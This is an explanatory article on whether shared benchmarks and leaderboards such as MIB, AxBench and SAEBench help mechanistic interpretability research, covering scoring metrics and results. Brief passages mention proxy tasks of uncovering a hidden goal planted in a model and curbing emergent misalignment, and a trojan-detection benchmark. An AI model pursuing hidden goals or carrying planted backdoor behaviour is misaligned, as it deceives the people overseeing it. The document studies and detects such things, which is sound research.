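# Whether standardized leaderboards help or harm mechanistic interpretability research

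## What is the dispute about?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers try to work out which parts of a trained model, usually a language model, do what. Since 2024 some of them have been building benchmarks for their methods, and since 2025 some of those benchmarks have come with leaderboards, which publicly rank methods by score. Supporters expect the rankings to show which methods work, while critics expect them to reward tuning, draw people away from open-ended exploration, or measure things with little bearing on AI safety.

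Researchers created the benchmarks because interpretability methods were hard to compare. For example, GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Suppose two researchers each claim to have found the circuit behind this, meaning the subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. One circuit has 26 attention heads (components that move information between word positions), and the other has fewer. If each reproduces most of what the full model does, it is unclear whose method is better.

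Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described both circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They traced the 26-head circuit by hand and built the smaller one as a comparison. On their account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. To test this, they replaced the output of every attention head outside the 26-head circuit with an average taken over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is who. The full model scores "Mary" above "John" by an average of 3.56 logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next words. With the circuit alone, the gap was 0.46 smaller, or 87% of the full model's gap.

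That percentage measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation, tested by intervention, reproduces the model's behaviour. The smaller circuit had a similar score, even though it leaves out eight backup heads that take over the copying when the usual heads fail. Wang and colleagues needed a further test to tell the circuits apart. They knocked out the same parts of each circuit and of the full model, then checked whether the circuit and the model still behaved alike. The smaller circuit did worse than the larger one when the knockouts were random, but both did about equally badly when the researchers searched for the most damaging knockouts.

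Even the 87% depends on how researchers run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it on the same 26-head circuit with small changes, cutting connections instead of whole heads or substituting values from one altered sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. So if our two researchers each pick their own test, both can report respectable scores and a reader still can't rank their results.

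### The tools

Most of these tests rely on activation patching. A researcher replaces an internal value with the one the model computes on another input, called the counterfactual input, to see what changes. For the Mary sentence, the counterfactual input might be the same sentence with different names. If patching a component changes the answer, the component matters for the task. If a researcher can patch everything outside a circuit without changing the answer, the circuit looks sufficient for the task.

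A circuit identifies locations in a model, but one location can hold several kinds of information. For example, the vector that represents "Paris" mixes together the city's continent, language and time zone. A featurizer is a function that maps such a vector into features meant to be easier to interpret. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test one. While the model reads a prompt about Paris, researchers set the feature that supposedly encodes the continent to the value it has for Tokyo. If that feature encodes the continent and not the language, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French.

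Two featurizers recur throughout the dispute. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels to reconstruct the model's activations from a few active features at a time, and researchers then have to work out what each feature represents. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is supervised. The researcher chooses a variable in advance, such as the continent, and the method looks for directions in activation space that match it. Either method has to beat a baseline, which is a simpler or competing method. An obvious baseline for a featurizer is the raw activation vector, while for a technique meant to make a model more honest, it is telling the model to be honest.

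### Benchmark, leaderboard, downstream task, proxy task

People on both sides often run these four terms together, and some of the quarrel comes from that.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, models and metrics on which researchers compare methods. For the benchmark RAVEL, Huang and colleagues published the data and the scoring rule, so anyone can score a method themselves. A leaderboard adds a public ranking, which creates a competition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up two leaderboards in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). Entrants upload their results, and the organisers score them on a private test set with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. The stated aims are to give researchers an incentive and to help people choose a tool.

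*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, by Sam Marks, defines a downstream task as one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as "Make this model more honest". "Find the circuit for this behaviour" is not a downstream task, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it, so the task can't show that a cruder approach would have done as well. MIB contains no downstream tasks by this definition. Its models answer science questions, but the entrants' job is to locate the mechanisms that produce the answers.

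A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal nobody can test directly, usually because the goal concerns models that do not exist yet. The term is central to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. One of their examples is uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately given a model. Another is stopping "emergent misalignment" (broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training) without changing the training data. This second example is also a downstream task.

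A proxy task could also become a leaderboard if someone froze it, fixed the models and the metric, and published a ranking. The choice between leaderboards and safety problems is therefore not a strict one. A critic can object to what MIB measures without objecting to rankings, or the reverse.

### Why there is no answer key

In image classification, every picture comes with a label that people chose beforehand, such as "Blenheim spaniel" or "Welsh springer", and a classifier's score is the share of pictures it labels correctly. Even someone who doubts that dog breeds matter can check whether the classifier named the breed on the label. ImageNet, the best-known collection of this kind, was inseparable from the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and companies competed fiercely over such distinctions.

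Nobody can supply the corresponding label for an explanation of how GPT-2 picks the name. Training produced the network's weights, and no engineer wrote down the steps, so there is no plan to check an explanation against. The 26-head circuit cannot serve as the label because it is itself a hypothesis, and it failed its discoverers' hardest test. The field therefore lacks ground truth here, meaning independent knowledge of what the model computes. Researchers intervene on the model instead. This yields real evidence, but the researcher chooses the intervention, and the choice affects what counts as correct.

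Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on how it is tested, even when the network's program is known. They use Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer (the architecture behind today's language models). One such program reports, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far were the letter x. The program uses the connection from the input to the network's attention head only to get each character's position, which is the same for every text. Replacing the connection's value with zeros breaks the program, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test, but not when the value is replaced with one from another text, because nothing changes.

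An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and concluded that three automated search methods recovered that circuit imperfectly. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components, and changed the answer key to fit the kind of substitution the methods used. All three then scored perfectly. If the answer key can change like this for a network compiled from a known program, a benchmark on a naturally trained model has to set by convention much of what a label would otherwise determine. Mueller and colleagues accept this, and they hold the counterfactual inputs constant because they also think the counterfactual largely defines the task.

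### From private tests to public rankings

Before 2024, most papers used their own evaluation methods. Miller and colleagues compared the patching procedures in seven studies published between 2020 and 2023 and found no two alike.

Shared test sets existed by 2023, when FIND was released for tools that describe a model's components in words, but many more appeared in 2024. Huang and colleagues released RAVEL in February and said that nobody had yet benchmarked the featurizers people were excited about. In July, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed the lack of known correct answers in *InterpBench* by training small transformers to run circuits they had specified in advance. The collection now has 86 of these transformers.

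The larger efforts came in 2025. AxBench compares ways of steering a model and of detecting concepts inside it, SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders with one another, and MIB, published in April, covers both circuits and featurizers. MIB grew partly out of the 2024 projects, with Gupta and Arcuschin from InterpBench and Huang and Geiger from RAVEL among its authors. Later that year the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. It was a modest start for a field this size; *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports four teams and ten methods.

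The turn towards concrete safety problems came in the same year. Marks had argued for it in a workshop talk in August 2024. He then wrote up the argument, and in a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he called the approach "practical interpretability". Nanda's team announced that completely reverse-engineering networks was no longer its main aim.

Since then, researchers have only partly adopted common standards. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still defines faithfulness by a different formula from MIB's. The *CircuitKIT* (2026) toolkit was built because circuit methods still ship in separate code repositories with incompatible formats. Standardizing circuit-finding would also not be enough, because existing circuit benchmarks test whether a method finds the right parts, while hardly anyone benchmarks explanations of what those parts do, as *Can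 Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out.

### Who holds what

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that interpretability researchers fool themselves easily. They differ over the remedy.

MIB (Mueller, Geiger et al.) argues that nobody can tell whether a new method improves on an old one as long as each paper picks its own metric. It calls for fixed tasks, counterfactuals and metrics so that results can build on each other.

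The researcher Zach Furman thinks no leaderboard can replace scientific care. He argues that mainstream machine learning can get by with loose methods because public benchmarks eliminate bad ideas, but that interpretability has no equivalent, so its researchers must design their own checks against self-deception.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic puts exploration first. They start with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and try whatever tools help until they understand what is going on. They find an objective task useful as a final check, but are wary of letting it guide the research.

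Both Marks and Nanda's team would judge interpretability research by whether it helps solve concrete problems. Marks asks researchers to show that they can use an insight to outperform methods from outside interpretability on a downstream task, even a toy one. Nanda's team wants each project to have a proxy task that measures progress toward a real safety goal.

People do not divide neatly between these positions. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue that interpretability needs evaluation criteria more than new methods, and that insights should be judged by whether they support concrete decisions outside interpretability research. This seems close to Marks's view, but three of the signatories, Tal Haklay, Anja Reusch and Sarah Wiegreffe, also helped build MIB.

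## How does a leaderboard turn an explanation into a score?

MIB has two leaderboards because interpretability methods tend to do two different jobs. In the circuit localization track, Mueller and colleagues rank methods that find the parts of a model that matter for a task. In the causal variable localization track, they rank methods that search a single activation vector for one quantity the researcher named in advance, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

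In both tracks, the organisers compute scores from files that teams upload, according to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for entries to a competition on MIB. A team in the circuit track uploads a folder for each pairing of model and task it wants to enter. The folder contains either an importance score for every component or connection in the model, or nine circuits of increasing size, the smallest with at most 0.1% of the model's connections and the largest with at most 50%. A team in the variable track uploads a trained featurizer, a second function that reverses it, and a script specifying where in the text to apply them. Teams may also describe their insights in a separate report of up to four pages, but the report does not count toward the score. A claim such as "these heads copy the name" is therefore scored as a list of numbers attached to parts of a network.

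### Tasks, models and test sets

MIB uses four tasks. The first is the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification, with 40,000 generated sentences. The second is addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", with about 75,000 questions. The other two are multiple-choice. One has 260 synthetic questions about the colours of objects ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the other, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), has about 7,500 school science questions, split into an easy set and a harder one.

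Mueller and colleagues chose the name task and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily, and the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had studied them less. The familiar tasks help check the benchmark itself, because MIB's scores would be suspect if they contradicted what several years of work on the name task had established. Mueller and colleagues report that MIB passes this sanity check by recovering known findings. But methods developed on familiar tasks may work well on little else. If a method also does well on science questions whose mechanisms nobody had investigated before, its earlier success is less likely to be a product of tuning to those tasks.

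The models are a similar mixture. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, is one of the most studied, while Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) has received little attention. Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion) are larger and more capable. A fifth model, which the organisers trained to contain a known circuit, serves as an extra check. The organisers don't test every model on every task, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind a skill that a model lacks. GPT-2 small, for example, completes 92% of the name sentences correctly but gets at most 10% right on any other task. After these and some technical exclusions, the first circuit results cover eleven pairings of model and task, not counting the fifth model.

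The organisers fixed counterfactual inputs for each question in advance. For a multiple-choice question, the counterfactual might reorder the options so that a different letter is correct. Mueller and colleagues point out that swapping a name for a random one in the name task would change the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name.

Teams train their methods on one part of the data, tune them on another, and can test them on a public test set before the organisers score them on a private one. BlackboxNLP allowed each team only two submissions a week, which made it harder to tune a method to the private set by submitting many variants.

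### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, the organisers run the model on an original input but patch everything outside the circuit with values from the counterfactual input. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer. This preference, m, is a logit difference: the raw score for the original input's correct answer minus the raw score for the counterfactual input's correct answer. Faithfulness is then

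f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component takes its counterfactual value. The bottom of the fraction is the distance between a model that has only counterfactual information to go on and the intact model. The top is how much of that distance the circuit recovers.

For example, suppose Mary does the giving in the counterfactual for the Mary sentence, so the right answer becomes "John". The intact model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than its logit for "John". With every component patched, it is 3 lower, so m(∅) is −3. A circuit that brings the difference back up to 2.6 recovers 5.6 of the 7 logits lost to patching, so f = 0.8.

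A circuit that restores a preference of 5.4 logits gets f = 1.2, meaning it favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components of the model that push against the right answer.

A single value of f describes one circuit at one size. Larger circuits have an advantage, since a circuit that includes the whole model gets f = 1 by definition. Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods rather than individual circuits, so they measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot it against size. They take two scores from the curve:

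- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at f = 1. Zero is best.

An invented example with only four sizes shows how the two can disagree.

| Share of connections in the circuit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f for method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
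| f for method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MIB estimates the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the heights at its two ends and adds up the results. For CPR this gives:

- Method A: (0.1 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 1.1) = 0.99
- Method B: (0.1 × 0.45) + (0.4 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 1.0) = 0.925

For CMD, the heights are the distances between f and 1. These are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 for method A, and 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 for method B:

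- Method A: (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.19
- Method B: (0.1 × 0.55) + (0.4 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.075

Method A wins on CPR and method B wins on CMD. A's lead on CPR comes entirely from the circuit that outperforms the model. If that circuit had scored 1.0 instead of 1.2, A's CPR would have been 0.90 and B would have won on both metrics. When no circuit scores above 1, CMD is 1 minus CPR, so the two metrics rank methods the same way.

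Mueller and colleagues consider both metrics valid but object that earlier papers mixed them up, for instance by searching for every component with any effect on a task and then judging the resulting circuit by how well it performs. CPR is suited to finding the parts that make the model good at the task. CMD is better suited to explaining what the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance, and by that standard A's high score at the third size is a defect.

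### Scoring a variable

In the variable track, the organisers first write a small program that expresses a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. For multiple-choice questions, the program finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. Its two variables are the position and the letter, and an entrant's featurizer has to find each in the model's activations.

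The question about the brown box has the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown), so the answer is D. A counterfactual version might put brown second and label the four options Q, X, M and T, which makes the answer X. The organisers run the model on the original question, but set the features that supposedly encode the answer's position to the values they take on the counterfactual. If the features do encode the position, the model should now answer B, the second letter in the original list. If the entrant claimed instead that the features encode the letter, the model should answer X.

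The score is the share of these interventions after which the model gives the answer the program predicts. Mueller and colleagues call it interchange intervention accuracy. In the name task, the program instead predicts the size of the model's preference for one name over the other, so the score is the average squared error of that prediction, and lower is better.

Using two variables makes it harder to score well by replacing too much. If an entrant swapped the entire vector, for example, the position and the letter would carry over together, and the model would answer X, which is right for the letter but wrong for the position.

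### The first results

Before opening the leaderboards, Mueller and colleagues ran existing methods themselves. In the circuit track, the most direct method patches each connection in turn to measure its exact effect, but a model has so many connections that this soon becomes too slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the model's output as if it changed linearly with each activation. Adding integrated gradients makes the estimates more accurate by repeating them at several points between the original and the counterfactual input. Mask optimisation trains an adjustable switch on every connection to preserve the model's behaviour while turning off as many connections as possible. Information flow routes use no interventions and keep a connection if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next.

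The table gives CMD for the three pairings on which Mueller and colleagues ran all of these methods. Each method scores connections rather than whole components, and the patching and mask methods use counterfactual values.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
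| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask optimisation methods lead the track, and that attribution patching with integrated gradients does best on average. The good methods score far better than random circuits, so the benchmark can clearly separate methods that work from methods that don't. The ranking of the top methods is less certain. Averaged over all eleven pairings, CMD is about 0.07 for attribution patching with integrated gradients and about 0.08 for the plain version, and the plain version does better with Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions (0.18 against 0.22). The evidence for mask optimisation comes from only the three pairings in the table, because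 it needs too much memory for the larger models, and on one of the three it is well behind.

Exact patching comes first on GPT-2 small but falls far behind on Qwen-2.5, which is surprising because it computes the effects that attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it tests one connection at a time, while testing a circuit involves removing many at once, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. However, mask optimisation considers many connections together and isn't the best method either.

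In the variable track, DAS came first. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1 on the easy science questions and on addition, where the variable is whether the model has to carry a one. Each figure is the percentage of interventions that had the predicted outcome, averaged over the model's layers. The figure for the best single layer is in brackets.

| Method | Letter | Position | Carried one |
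|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

A neuron here means a single entry of the raw activation vector, with no featurizer applied. Mueller and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by training a mask in both cases to select those that best matched the variable. Although SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons, their features scored lower on average in nine of the ten comparisons across the science, colour and addition tasks, and tied in the tenth.

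However, the SAEs were public ones that had not been trained for these tasks, and Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method. They also describe SAEs as highly variable, sometimes close to the best method and sometimes close to the worst. On an additional task from RAVEL, SAE features did beat neurons at isolating a city's continent in Gemma-2.

DAS's lead is less informative than it looks, because DAS is the only method that learns its features with supervision. Mueller and colleagues call the result unsurprising for that reason. The result does show that the variables can be found, at least approximately, in directions that span multiple neurons.

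### The judgements inside the scores

Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark is a claim about what a field should consider important. Their claim is that a key goal of much interpretability research is to locate mechanisms or concepts precisely and confirm the location by intervention. Few researchers would object to that as one goal among several, but two teams could submit the same circuit for the name task with opposite accounts of what its heads do and receive the same score.

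The choice of intervention is also a judgement. Mueller and colleagues defend counterfactual patching on the grounds that it only gives components values they would take on some real input, whereas adding noise or inserting constants can push a model into states it would never reach. This is a good reason, but the choice favours methods that use the same kind of patching. On the name task with GPT-2 small, attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 when it uses counterfactual values and 0.29 when it uses averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because counterfactual patching is closer to how they evaluate the circuits. The difference is therefore not strong evidence that counterfactual patching finds truer circuits.

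Large circuits affect the score more than small ones do. Both metrics are areas over circuit size, so circuits with more than half of the model's connections account for half of the width, and circuits with fewer than 1% account for only a hundredth. MIB takes no measurements between 50% and 100%, and the trapezoidal rule connects those two points with a straight line. As a result, a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would get a CMD of about 0.75, which is roughly what random circuits get in practice. A person would have the best chance of understanding circuits below 1%, but a method that went from useless to perfect on them, and stayed the same elsewhere, would improve its CMD by only about 0.01.

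MIB also needs a common measure of size for circuits made of whole components and circuits made of individual connections, so it counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. Some such rule is unavoidable, and this one is reasonable, but it means that including a whole component adds a lot to a circuit's measured size. On the name task with GPT-2 small, attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CMD of 0.27 when it selects components and 0.03 when it selects connections. Mueller and colleagues think the added size is probably why component-level circuits do badly. The rule puts researchers at a disadvantage if they think in terms of attention heads, as Wang and colleagues did when they traced the 26-head circuit.

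In the variable track, results depend heavily on averaging over layers. Swapping the whole vector, which uses no featurizer and explains nothing about how the vector is organised, moves the letter correctly 100% of the time in Llama-3.1's best layer, compared with 99% for DAS. DAS scores higher on the letter only because its average over all layers is 20 points higher. That average is useful because it measures whether a method can separate the letter from everything else in layers where they are mixed together. But swapping the whole vector is enough for someone who only wants to find one place where the model stores its answer.

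In the variable track, the organisers also discard every example where the model gets the original question or its counterfactual wrong. The program they compare the model with always gives the right answer, so this leaves only examples where the two agree. As a result, nobody can earn points for explaining the model's mistakes.

The most consequential judgement may be people's choice of variables. A method gets credit for finding the quantity that the organisers wrote into their program, but none for finding a different quantity that the model actually uses. This is a particular problem for SAEs, whose main attraction is that they might find features nobody thought to look for. It also makes low scores hard to interpret. The organisers' program adds 17 and 75 as a person would, by carrying a one from the units to the tens. If a method could find the carried one inside the model and replace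 it with the zero from 11 + 71, the model should answer 82 instead of 92. No method made this kind of change reliably, and even DAS reached only 65% in Llama-3.1's best layer. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may represent the carried one in a form that current featurizers can't isolate, or may not carry a one at all. A better method would raise the score only in the first case.

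## What do shared benchmarks give the field?

Supporters make at least five separate claims for shared benchmarks:

- Researchers can compare methods on equal terms.
- They can drop weak methods early, before anyone spends years on them.
- Progress becomes cumulative, because each team can build on the best result so far.
- People who only want to use a tool can look up which one works.
- Outsiders can contribute without having to design their own evaluation first.

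A benchmark can provide some of these benefits without the others. For example, any shared test makes comparison easier, but progress accumulates only if the test measures something worth improving and is precise enough to detect small gains.

### The common task method

The general argument for shared benchmarks predates interpretability, and the linguist Mark Liberman traces it to American research on speech recognition and machine translation. In the 1960s the engineer John Pierce attacked this research as unscientific, and government funding for it mostly ended. When the defence research agency DARPA returned to the subject in the 1980s, it required projects to use shared data and automatic scoring, so that an impressive demonstration would not be enough. Liberman calls this the common task method and says that progress under it usually comes from many small improvements.

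The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), credits shared benchmarks with much of machine learning's success. Such a benchmark needs public training data that include the right answers, competitors working on the same prediction task, and a referee that automatically scores their entries on data they have not seen.

Interpretability only partly meets these conditions. MIB comes closest, with its private test set, but few teams entered its 2025 competition. With AxBench and SAEBench, researchers run the published code themselves and report their own scores. The biggest difference is that naturally trained models have no answer key, so a benchmark has to score something else.

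Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field suffers because it lacks pressure to show gains on established benchmarks. They write that new methods in mainstream machine learning have to show such gains, and that the benchmarks there have moved from toy problems to realistic ones. They see AxBench and MIB as a start on the same process in interpretability.

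### Problems that someone else chose

Comparing tools on equal terms is of little use if researchers pick problems their tools happen to solve. Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, argues that much of the field did this and calls the result "streetlight interpretability". In 2023 he set two challenges to test the tools on problems their users had not chosen. For each, he trained a small network on a secret labelling rule and asked others to recover the rule from the network.

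The first network classified images of handwritten digits. It had learned to output 1 for images very close to or very far from one particular image, and 0 for those in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked this out by finding "detectors" and "anti-detectors" for that image inside the network, then confirmed it by intervening on the network. The second network sorted pairs of numbers using an arbitrary formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked, but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the formula, because the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby examples. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He also took it as evidence against the hope that networks generally contain tidy programs. Researchers who choose their own problems are less likely to find such evidence.

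One person solved the first challenge without mechanistic interpretability, by playing with the model and using a hint from Casper. Casper regrets giving the hint, but only a task open to any method could have shown that a simpler approach was enough.

Both challenges were toys, as Casper says. He and his colleagues also built a larger benchmark from trojans, hidden behaviours planted in a model and set off by a trigger. An image classifier might, for example, label any photo containing a certain sticker as a goldfish. They planted 12 trojans in a classifier trained on ImageNet. Each tool then produced images meant to reveal a trigger, and paid workers tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, workers chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. This benchmark does have an answer key, because the researchers knew what they had planted.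 It also measures whether a tool helps people learn something true and useful about the model, which MIB's scores don't.

Casper turned the benchmark into a competition, held in 2024. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the original 12 trojans, or find the triggers of four further secret trojans by any means. Entrants' methods set a new record on the original 12, but the organisers concluded that it was still hard to help people identify trojans reliably.

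### AxBench and the case against SAEs

The clearest example of a benchmark affecting opinion in the field came in early 2025 and concerned steering, which means changing a model's internal activations so that a chosen concept appears in its answers. Anthropic had made steering famous in 2024 by turning up an SAE feature until its model talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. That demonstration did not show whether SAEs steer better than other methods, including simply asking the model to mention the bridge.

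*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods at two layers in each of two sizes of the model Gemma-2. At each layer it used 500 concepts, taken from labels that an automated pipeline had written for SAE features. Others had already trained and released the SAEs. Most of the competing methods learned each concept from up to 144 short examples, half of which contained it. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

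The steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with a 0 on any of them gets 0. Combining the scores this way matters because stronger steering usually brings in more of the concept but makes the answer worse. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

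| Method | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Average over all four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. Difference in means, a much cruder method, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and it still beat the SAEs. In a concept-by-concept comparison, prompting beat the SAEs 94.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

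The benchmark also helps users choose a method, though the best choice depends on their goal. Wu and colleagues separately tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Difference in means, a very simple method that uses the model's activations, scored 0.942, and prompting scored 0.929. Prompting is the better starting point for controlling a model's output, while difference in means is slightly better for monitoring a model for a concept.

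Wu and colleagues noted that the SAEs' low scores partly reflect bad labels, because the automated labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. To correct for this, they used their training examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the SAEs' steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

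### Progress or tuning?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. A feature can respond to a concept in the input without making the model write about it. For example, one feature is active on the word "primary", but turning it up makes the model repeat "school", as if completing a phrase. They found that features in early layers mostly respond to the input, while features in later layers have more influence on the output.

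To find useful features, they amplify each one on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), check whether the model becomes more likely to produce the words associated with that feature, and discard the features that do badly. The table compares their scores on Gemma-2-9B, using the strictest filter, with those of Wu and colleagues.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
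| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement. That is true relative to the published SAE scores, but much of the gain appeared before they applied the filter. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the gain may come from instability in the judge or from a different sample of instructions, since Wu and colleagues had not released theirs. At layer 31, the score rose from the published 0.140 to 0.387 without filtering, which is a larger difference than the gap between SAEs and difference in means in the original table. Comparing a new run with another team's published scores can therefore be an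 unequal test of the methods, even when both teams use the same benchmark.

The filtered scores also appear to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover every concept. If so, part of the improvement comes from dropping the concepts that SAEs handle worst. A fairer comparison would score every method on the same reduced list.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange forum posts, and kept the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, though it remained behind prompting. Testing features for their effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues recommend, added only a little. However, prompting also scored higher with the new labels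 than with the old ones, so the new concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where a concept was plainly in the answer but the judge gave no points for including it.

These results don't appear to come from tuning alone. Arad and colleagues developed their filter using a different measure, which counts how often the associated words appear in the steered text, before testing it on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted their settings on one layer and seven forums, and held out another layer and the remaining forums to check the result. Later work also supports their basic point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, across multiple steering methods and tasks, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it.

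But the progress is smaller than the titles of the replies suggest. SAEs now come much closer to fine-tuning under favourable conditions, while prompting still scores about twice as high as the best filtered SAE result. The two replies also disagree about what went wrong in the first place. Anyone who gave up on SAEs for steering after AxBench made a defensible practical choice, but would have been wrong to conclude that SAE features have little influence on what a model writes. Early rejection is only as reliable as the explanation for the low score. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team also scaled back its SAE research in 2025, but on the basis of its own tests.)

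The best evidence that AxBench led to cumulative progress comes from work that doesn't use SAEs. Because prompting kept outperforming steering, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas popular steering methods intervene with equal strength at every word. They then trained a steering method to imitate the uneven pattern. They report that it outperforms existing steering methods and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Trying to explain a strong baseline thus led to a finding about how models work as well as a higher score.

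These follow-ups also give some support to the claim about outsiders. Heyman and Vandeputte work at Nokia Bell Labs, and Jørgensen and Hansen at the Technical University of Denmark. Both pairs challenged a result from Stanford without having to invent a new test. Jørgensen and Hansen could process most forums within a day on one server.

### SAEBench and the usual measures

SAEBench is meant to compare the new SAE designs that researchers keep proposing. Researchers have mostly justified these designs with two measures, reconstruction and sparsity. Reconstruction is how much of its ability to predict text the model keeps when its activations are replaced with the SAE's copy of them. Sparsity is how few features are active at a time. A design counts as better if it reconstructs more accurately at the same sparsity.

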